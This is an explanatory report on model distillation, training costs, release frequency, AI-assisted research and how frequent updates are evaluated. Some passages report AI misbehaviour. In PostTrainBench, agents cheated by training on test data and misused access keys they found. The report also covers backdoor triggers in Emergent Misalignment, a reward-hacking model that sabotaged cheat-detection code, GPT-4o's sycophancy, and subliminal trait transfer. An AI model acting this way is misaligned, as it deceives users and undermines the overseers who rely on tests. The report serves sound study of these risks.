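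Other ways to combine skills typically have problems, according to VESSL AI, an AI infrastructure company: training on all areas at once makes them interfere with one another, training on one area after another causes forgetting, and averaging the specialists' weights can fail to reproduce their skills. But the K2 Team combined five specialists' weights directly and kept most of their gains.

Many developers adopted Xiaomi's approach within the year. Lambert's list includes DeepSeek-V4 and the latest GPT models, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) places the methods behind Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 in the same family. DeepSeek compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary, whereas Xiaomi uses only the token that the student wrote, which takes less compute but is noisier. Xiaomi later applied the recipe to MiMo-V2.5, which also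 handles images. Micius-Flash uses four teachers and sends each task to the one responsible for its category.

### When the teacher can't help

A student that only imitates its teacher can't be expected to become much more capable than it, so someone still has to make the teacher. Outcome rewards and using different teachers for different areas both loosen this limit, but they rely on reinforcement learning to find new solutions. Imitation can also be shallow. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier research in which students trained on teacher-written text learned the teacher's style and confidence but not its factual accuracy.

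*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that on-policy distillation works only if the student and teacher reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that the student has not already met in training. A teacher with a higher benchmark score therefore doesn't always produce a better student. These conditions may explain why teachers made from the student's own starting model work well, since they reason in much the same way as the student but have learned something new.

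On-policy distillation is difficult when the student is much weaker than the teacher. The teacher scores only text that the student generates, so it can't reinforce a good approach that the student never produces. Developers therefore usually first train the student on text generated by the teacher, as Alibaba did, so that the student can produce good approaches for on-policy distillation to refine.

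A very small student may also lack the capacity to capture all of the teacher's knowledge. When Hinton and colleagues shrank their student to 30 units per layer, moderate temperatures worked best, because they reduce the influence of the teacher's least likely answers. With 300 or more units per layer, the exact temperature hardly mattered.

### Hidden traits

Distillation can also transfer traits that nobody intended to teach. In the 2025 experiments that introduced "subliminal learning", researchers instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a student model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the teacher's.

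Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on narrow conditions. They trained students on 10,000 number sequences with LoRA adapters of different ranks. The share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but was only 22.0% at rank 256. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. The teacher and student were the same model apart from the instruction to the teacher, so the results provide little evidence about transfer between unrelated models.

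The effect also depended on the text that came before the question. Qwen models normally start with a short default instruction that gives the model's name. Students that trained with this instruction showed the strongest effect when the researchers also tested them with it. Without it, the rank-32 student named wolves only 12.9% of the time. When the researchers switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the instruction, most of the effect on other animals remained. The student had apparently linked the preference to that word.

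The effect appeared in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1, and preferences for some animals never transferred. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile and results from LoRA and matching context. However, it appeared reliably in the 2025 experiments that fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

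Given these results, hidden preferences are unlikely to pass easily through filtered text in large runs with full fine-tuning. The results are less reassuring about on-policy distillation, which Nief and colleagues did not test. In that method, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, which may contain traces of a trait that a text filter would miss. The specialists and student in the 2026 recipe also come from the same starting model, as the teacher and student did in these experiments.

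### Distilling a rival's model

Training on teacher-written text doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, so a company can use a competitor's model as the teacher. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and said this broke its terms of service and regional access restrictions.

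AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly sought examples of coding and tool use, while DeepSeek sought reasoning. According to the law and policy site Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation to a US House committee, claiming that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

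Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and says that leading laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Its complaint is about the lack of permission and the deception, particularly the false accounts. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

Anthropic's counts are evidence of how much text the accounts collected, but not of how much of it the companies used in training or how much it helped. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to distil R1 into smaller models. They could still be useful, since Muennighoff and colleagues got large gains from only 1,000 examples, but they could not replace the rest of a leading model's training.

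*DeepSeek-R1*, published before Anthropic's accusation, says that V3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberate use of synthetic data. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. This explanation covers V3's pretraining, not the later claims about employees or false accounts.

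DeepSeek also reports testing reinforcement learning on a base model that couldn't have learned from the output of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The base model, Qwen2-Math-7B, came out in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 steps of training, it solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. Reinforcement learning can thus substantially improve reasoning without a rival's reasoning model as a teacher. The experiment doesn't show how much DeepSeek's larger models gained from other companies' outputs.

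## What a model update costs, and why releases have become more frequent

Continued pretraining, post-training and distillation all start from existing weights, so a laboratory that reuses a base model saves most of the cost and time of building one. It can then release models more often, provided each update is enough of an improvement to sell. This explains much of the rapid succession of releases at some companies in 2024 and 2025. It explains less in 2026, because post-training has become expensive and other causes have become more important.

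### What Olmo 3 cost, stage by stage

Few developers publish how long each stage of training took. *Olmo 3* reports these times for the 32-billion-parameter model. On a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, about 56 days passed from the start of training to the evaluation of the Think version. The chip-hours in the table are the number of chips multiplied by the time.

| Stage | Tokens | Chips | Days | Chip-hours |
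|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion | 512, then 1,024 | 44.5 | 977,000 |
| Mid-training | Two runs of 100 billion | 512 for each run | 1.5 | 37,000 |
| Longer context | 100 billion | 1,024 | 1 | 25,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Not given | 256 for each of four runs | 2 | 37,000 |
| DPO | Not given | 64 for each run | Several | Not given |
| Reinforcement learning | Not given | Not given | 5 | Not given |
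| Longer reinforcement learning, for Olmo 3.1 | Not given | 224 | 21 | 113,000 |

Pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and each mid-training run about 2 × 10²², less than a fiftieth as much, using the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens. The developers estimate that the 56 days cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. This estimate includes the whole cluster for all 56 days, although pretraining used only half of it for the first nine and a half days.

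The last row shows the cost of an update when nothing else has to change. The 21 extra days of reinforcement learning that produced Olmo 3.1 used about 11% as many chip-hours as training the base model. At the same price per chip-hour, that is roughly $226,000, compared with $2.1 million for the base model. The time saving was proportionally much smaller, since the base model took 47 days to train.

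The original post-training took nine days, partly because the developers had to repeat it. They say theory is little help in choosing the best settings for a new base model, so they ran supervised fine-tuning at four learning rates in parallel. Comparing and merging the results took another half a day. DPO needed about 18 hours of computation but took several days because the cluster was unstable. The same instability delayed reinforcement learning by at least a day.

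Two other papers show that fine-tuning can take a much larger share of compute when a developer starts from an already pretrained model. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 235,000 chip-hours for pretraining, 12,000 for mid-training, 2,000 for longer contexts and 4,000 for post-training, so post-training took less than 2% of the total. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages made by continued pretraining. The recorded runs that led to the released model took about 53,000 chip-hours, with 66% for continued pretraining, 32% for supervised fine-tuning and just over 1% for reinforcement learning.

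All three ledgers leave out much of the work. The Olmo developers worked out their recipe on models with at most 7 billion parameters before the 56 days began, and the Indic ledger excludes tests, retries and discarded runs. The research group Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. A team that reuses a base model avoids a final pretraining run but still has to pay for the experiments behind its new post-training.

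### Post-training is no longer cheap

The Olmo figures are a poor guide to the leading laboratories of 2026. Lambert reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate in which post-training at those laboratories has far overtaken pretraining. DeepSeek's post-training also grew sharply relative to its pretraining between V3 and V3.2.

Pretraining's share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute fell from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, but the companies have kept putting compute into new base models, and the amount may have grown. If their total compute tripled every year, it would be about 20 times as large by the end of the period. Pretraining compute would then have roughly doubled, while post-training compute, whose share rose from 5% to 55%, would have grown more than 200-fold.

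Lambert gives several reasons why reinforcement learning takes so much computing power. Long attempts fill the chips' memory, and language models have to grade any work that a program can't check. Monitoring adds to the cost as well, and OpenAI puts that overhead at about 20% of the computation it monitors. The attempts have also become much longer. Microsoft AI measured a million of them during one day of a production run:

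| Task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

These durations limit how fast a team can finish an update, because each training step needs completed attempts. Olmo's longer run added 1,550 steps in 21 days, or about 20 minutes per step. If every step had to wait 93 minutes for a software engineering attempt, those steps would take 100 days. Developers avoid much of this wait by starting new attempts before the old ones finish. Extra chips allow more attempts at once but do little to shorten a single attempt, because each action depends on the result of the previous one.

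So a small update that uses an existing recipe does save money, but it saves proportionally less time, and a large round of reinforcement learning can eliminate both savings.

### Do the updates sell?

OpenAI is the best example of a company that sold several generations of models built on one base. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI used GPT-4o's base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. Results from month-by-month knowledge tests are consistent with this for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but suggest a different base for GPT-5.2. The improvement was also fairly cheap at first, and as late as June 2025 SemiAnalysis described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small, especially compared with pretraining.

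But OpenAI did not apply the method to its largest model. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI held off on post-training GPT-4.5 further because scaling up post-training requires a lot of testing, particularly on large new models, and good training data that takes time to design and collect. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding, and a smaller model let it release something competitive sooner.

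Revenue figures are consistent with the argument but can't confirm it. According to Epoch AI (2026), the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion in August 2026. Some customers were paying for new base models, and the figures don't separate them from those paying for updates.

An update can also sell because it is cheaper. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), reports that OpenAI halved its price with GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and that Claude Opus 5.5 costs 40% less than the version before it. Customers may have to rewrite their prompts to get the full saving. In a demonstration by Anthropic's Lance Martin, moving an old prompt from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 cut the cost of handling a support ticket from 2.45 to 2.02 cents, and rewriting the prompt for the new model cut it to 1.83 cents. Some requests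 written for Opus 5 return an error on Opus 5.5.

A commentary on another Chinese site, 钛媒体's *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”* (2026), argues that commercial pressure now drives many releases, a trend it calls "release inflation". It notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock-market listing, at a price 20% below GPT-6 Astra's, while reporting a quarterly operating loss of $10.9 billion. The timing suggests a commercial motive but is weak evidence of one. The date was not purely a commercial choice, since the same article says that safety and alignment problems had delayed the model by about a month.

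### Counting releases

Almost every count shows that releases have become more frequent, but the numbers depend on the counting rules. 新智元 counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI in the first 265 days of 2026. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) covers releases from seven laboratories between March 2023 and mid-July 2026.

| Who counted | Companies | Period | Average gap |
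|---|---|---|---|
| 新智元 | Anthropic and OpenAI | January to 22 September 2026 | 19 days |
| 新智元 | Ten Chinese companies, at least 28 models | The same | 9 days |
| 新智元 | All twelve companies | The same | 6 days |
| Segreto | Seven laboratories | January to mid-July 2026 | 8 days |
| Segreto | Anthropic alone | The same | 29 days |
| Segreto | OpenAI alone | The same | 35 days |

The combined gap is shorter than any single company's because the rates add up:

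1 / combined gap = 1 / gap₁ + 1 / gap₂ + …

Anthropic releases a model every 29 days and OpenAI every 35, so together they release one about every 16 days. Adding more companies always shortens the combined gap, even if none of them has become faster. For example, seven companies that each released a model every 56 days would together average one every 8 days.

Segreto therefore calls the industry-wide figure largely a composition effect. This explains why the combined gap is so short, but not why it has shrunk since 2024, because the two leading companies have sped up about as much as the group:

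| Average gap | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 116 days | 55 days | 29 days |
| OpenAI | 103 days | 52 days | 35 days |
| All seven laboratories | 29 days | 14 days | 8 days |

The trend isn't universal. Google's average gap widened in 2026, and by July Meta had gone fifteen months without a new frontier language model.

The measured interval between releases also depends on what counts as a flagship. 新智元 gives Anthropic an average gap of 46 days for the first half of 2026, compared with 29 days in Segreto's count to mid-July. Segreto excludes image, video and embedding models, and counts a family of models launched on the same day once. GPT-6 Sol and Luna are therefore one release in that count, but would be two if separately named models were counted.

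Counting version names can overstate or understate how many updates a company has released. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, held it back, and released the retrained model in November as GPT-6.2, so counting version numbers gives one more update than customers received. Google released Gemini 4 in variants named Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon between late September and late November, which could count as one model or four. A company can also look faster because it sells more kinds of model. 新智元 reports that Anthropic's average gap between releases fell to 26 days in the second half of the year, but the three Opus releases it dates came 57 and 60 days apart. The average gap was shorter because Anthropic released other models in between.

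Extrapolations from such counts differ widely. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, predicted a new model every day by early 2027. Segreto's projections reach that rate around 2029 or 2030 for the industry and around 2031 for Anthropic alone. He is sceptical even of those projections, because part of the speed-up came from companies releasing improvements in smaller pieces instead of saving them for an annual flagship, a change they can make only once.

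### More computing power and faster pretraining

A company with more chips can release more often even if it never reuses a base model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold per year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, which Epoch AI says is triple the 2025 figure.

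Adding chips shortens pretraining more easily than it shortens reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's pretraining took 977,000 chip-hours, which 10,240 chips could in principle finish in four days. Very large clusters lose some efficiency, and the leading laboratories use their chips to train much larger models. But for a model of a given size, the time a company saves by reusing a base model shrinks as its cluster grows.

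The latest generation also shows that companies can release models frequently while still pretraining new ones. On the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits large investments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and its published pretraining losses fell faster in 2026 than before. 新智元 reports that Google began pretraining Gemini 4 in July 2026, and 钛媒体 dates the first Gemini 4 release to late September. If both are right, Google trained the model from scratch and released it in about three months. The variants that followed roughly every month may share that pretraining run, although neither outlet says so.

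### AI that does research

Laboratories also use AI to build the next models, which could speed up every stage. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measuring how much of this work AI performs. Anthropic reported that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

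According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic measured how much of its AI research and development was automated by extracting about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated its level of automation. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous. The trend is hard for outsiders to verify because Claude both collected the evidence and graded it.

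The 26% figure also can't be read as a gain in speed. If AI performs a share f of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

With f at 0.26, even an infinitely fast AI would make the whole process only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, the remaining 74% would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast. This is possible because AI helps with most of that work, but the human part can limit the speedup. The Decoder, a technology site, reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

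Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation group METR, calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that each line of code is as useful and as concise as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

METR then examined the question from inside the company, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI accounts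 for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, this means that progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The evidence for the acceleration is better than the evidence for its cause. METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's internal benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR cites no decisive evidence that AI is responsible. METR may have seen better evidence than it could publish. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most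 informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's estimate but also gives the case against it. The results from public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos arrived, with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Only the scores of unreleased models rule out this explanation, and outsiders can't test those models. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

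AI assistance came too late to explain the earlier increase in releases. The gap between releases had already halved at both Anthropic and OpenAI between 2024 and 2025, but in a METR experiment with experienced open-source developers, AI tools from early 2025 made tasks take 19% longer. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools, tasks took 18% less time for returning developers and 4% less for new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The developers did not work at AI laboratories, where the tools may have helped sooner.

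In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst offers another explanation for the early speed-up. Capability progress accelerated at least 18 months before AI helped researchers much, and the cause may have been that laboratories were scaling up expensive new methods from a very low base. Such a boost is temporary, because post-training's share of compute can grow elevenfold from 5% to 55% but can't then double. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted for this reason that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's assessment shows no slowdown at Anthropic up to October 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

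### Agents that post-train other models

If AI agents could do post-training by themselves, updates might need very little human work. *PostTrainBench* tests this ability by giving an agent a small base model, a target benchmark and a fixed amount of compute. The agent decides what data to use and how to train the model. According to Epoch AI, which tracks the results, the agent gets no starter code or human help, and the final score is an average across four base models and seven benchmarks.

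The best agent in the paper brought the base models to an average of 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers. The agents had one advantage, because they trained for one benchmark at a time while the official versions had to do well on a wide range of tasks. This specialisation sometimes helped an agent beat the official version. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own version scored 67%.

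Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A laboratory that let such agents run its post-training would have to check their methods as well as their scores, which would use up some of the human time it had saved.

These results come from agents much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the gap has probably narrowed. The test also covers only small models and short projects. A good score would show that an agent can do focused fine-tuning, but updating a flagship model also involves building new training environments and keeping large clusters running for weeks.

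### Smaller steps or faster progress

More frequent releases could mean that companies divide the same progress into smaller pieces, or that they make more progress. The average gain per release is

gain per release = yearly progress × average gap in years

Between 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's average gap between model releases fell from 116 days to 55. METR treats most of that period as having a single rate of progress. If the rate was steady, releases became more frequent because each one contained about half as much improvement as before.

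In 2026 the gap between releases fell to 29 days, making releases 1.9 times as frequent. METR estimates that progress on Anthropic's index also became 1.9 times as fast, so the average improvement per release stayed about the same. If progress became only 1.4 times as fast, which is the estimate for all developers, the average improvement would have shrunk by about a quarter. The two figures of 1.9 match partly by luck, because they cover different periods and METR's data includes models that Anthropic never released. But the comparison suggests that the two halvings of the gap had different causes, and that "release inflation" describes 2025 better than 2026.

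### Which years the argument fits

In 2023 and early 2024, reusing base models had not yet led to frequent flagship releases. Pretraining used two-thirds of the leading companies' compute, and in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI still averaged more than three months between releases.

The argument best fits the period from late 2024 to the end of 2025. OpenAI went from o1 to GPT-5.1 apparently without a new base model, and DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, V3.1 and V3.2. Labs had used so little reinforcement learning at first that adding a little more brought large gains, and AI tools were not yet saving researchers much time. But even in this period, reusing base models doesn't fully explain the more frequent releases. SemiAnalysis credits Anthropic, xAI and especially Google with significant gains from larger pretraining runs, and Anthropic's releases became more frequent at about the same rate as OpenAI's.

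In 2026, reusing a base model explains the updates within a model generation better than it explains the overall pace of releases. The leading companies now spend most of their compute on the stages after pretraining, which were supposed to need little, and they have also trained new base models. Reuse still makes the most difference to companies that could never afford pretraining. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on a trillion-parameter model that another company had already trained.

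## Evaluating models that are updated every few weeks

Developers test a model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour before releasing it. Anthropic and OpenAI now release models about once a month, which makes it harder for testers to keep up. A test result applies only to the checkpoint tested, and a small update can change a model's behaviour greatly. Testing an update thoroughly may also take as long as testing a new model. If all this is true, a company that releases every month must either test each version less thoroughly or rely on results from an older one.

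### Early and late checkpoints

Strictly speaking, a result stops applying as soon as further training changes the weights. Testers rely on neighbouring checkpoints behaving much alike, which they usually do, but DPO made Olmo 3 7B more sycophantic. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports that its joint work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. Testers who saw only an early checkpoint would underestimate this tendency.

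Testing only the final checkpoint has a different weakness, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The attack happened much earlier in development, so a test shortly before release could not have caught it. Apollo also notes that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

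### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, a routine update made GPT-4o flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. Each involves new post-training. Researchers test many small changes separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it for launch. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

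OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To see how this can happen, suppose in an invented example that an honest answer scores 0.6 on the main reward and 0.3 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9.

| Weight of user feedback | Honest answer's total | Flattering answer's total |
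|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.55 |

If the weight starts at 10% and two changes each add 10 percentage points, the honest answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both. Reinforcement learning then makes flattery more likely. Testing each change separately would not reveal this.

OpenAI did test the combined model, however, and most of the results were good:

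| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | – | Not part of the launch process |

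The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that the new reward used. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test based on those ratings. OpenAI chose to follow these results over the experts' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

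OpenAI then said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, add an optional early test phase for some updates, and publish fuller release notes. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

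This is good evidence that a small update can change behaviour greatly, but weaker evidence that OpenAI needed more time. The company tested the right model, but it had no test for the behaviour that changed and gave too little weight to a warning it had before launch.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) caused a larger change on purpose. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. Then they asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

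The model's other answers stayed normal when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the insecure code alone did not cause the misalignment. The model seems to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would deceive its users. The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers mainly when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed the model.

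Flawed rewards can unintentionally have a similar effect to training on such data. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat at programming tasks, then ran reinforcement learning in real coding environments where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in other ways. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks.

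According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan warns that intense training can amplify the effect of a mistake in even one of them. Some recently reported alignment incidents involved faulty environments.

Many updates have no such effect. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp scored much like its predecessor after training on more than 940 billion further tokens. The 6,000 coding examples were far less data but changed GPT-4o's behaviour far more, so the amount of further training doesn't reliably indicate how much testing an update needs.

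### How long outside tests take

Testing time fell sharply in 2025. In April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week for o3, compared with six months of testing before GPT-4's release. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. METR had about three weeks with o3 and o4-mini before their release.

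Several outside assessments in 2026 are longer, partly because they cover more than one model. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a non-profit laboratory's six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research has sent six people to OpenAI for four months. The last column of the table divides the length of each assessment by the company's average gap between releases that year, using Segreto's count.

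| Assessment | Company | Time | Releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, tests of o3 and o4-mini (2025) | OpenAI | About 3 weeks | 0.4 |
| METR, pace of AI research (2026) | Anthropic | 11 weeks | 2.7 |
| Transluce, quality of alignment tests (from December 2026) | OpenAI | 6 weeks | 1.2 |
| Apollo Research, attempts to subvert control (from November 2026) | OpenAI | 4 months | 3.5 |

At that pace, OpenAI would release three or four models while Apollo's team was at work. Much of the four months in the table goes into questions about the whole company, so an update may not need that long. A team that has already built a test can often repeat it on a new version within days. Other tests are slow every time because they depend on human participants, and more computing power doesn't make people work faster. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of having novices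 simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without.

Reviews of a company's evidence take time too. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on AI automating research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very low. METR found that a staff survey was too small and its answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed only because further evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

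METR published the review on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a newer and stronger model, Mythos Preview, and the review's conclusion didn't apply to it. The review found errors and led Anthropic to plan changes to the report, but it came too late to inform the release.

### When an updated model counts as new

If testers can't examine every version thoroughly, someone has to decide which versions need a full assessment. The laboratories set their own rules in safety frameworks, where they name dangerous capabilities in advance and explain when they will test for them. The European Union and California have laws covering some of the same decisions.

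| Rule | Change that triggers it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2024 version) | A fourfold rise in effective compute, as judged by tests in risky areas, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation | Full assessment |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | Among others, an incremental update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability | New assessment |
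| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025 version) | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | Further risk assessment |
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) | Another company modifies a model, using more than a third of its original training compute | That company takes on a provider's duties for the modification |
| EU code of practice (2025) | A change that materially undermines the earlier case that the risks are acceptable | Updated report to the EU's AI Office |
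| California's SB 53 (2025) | A "substantially modified version" of a frontier model | Public report by the time of deployment |

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, it doubles the effective compute of a run of a given size. Under Anthropic's 2024 rule, gains from post-training therefore counted as well as gains from larger runs, and the six-month limit covered small improvements that never amounted to a fourfold increase at once.

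The EU's one-third test measures computation rather than behaviour. Suppose a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and another company fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens in total. One third of the original training would be about 5 trillion tokens, so a modification like the one in *Emergent Misalignment* would fall short of the threshold by a factor of more than a million. This is a smaller gap in the regulation than it seems, because the test determines which company has a provider's legal duties, not whether the modified model is safe. If the modifying company can't find out how much compute the original model took, the guidelines let it use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

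The guidelines treat a provider's own updates differently. Everything the provider does after the large pretraining run counts as part of the same model's life, so its own post-training never makes the model legally new, and its duties continue throughout. Companies that sign the code of practice must update their report when further post-training, new tools or more computation at the time of use materially change the model's capabilities. If the change is planned, they must update the report before making it. They must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, but at its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release about six models in that time.

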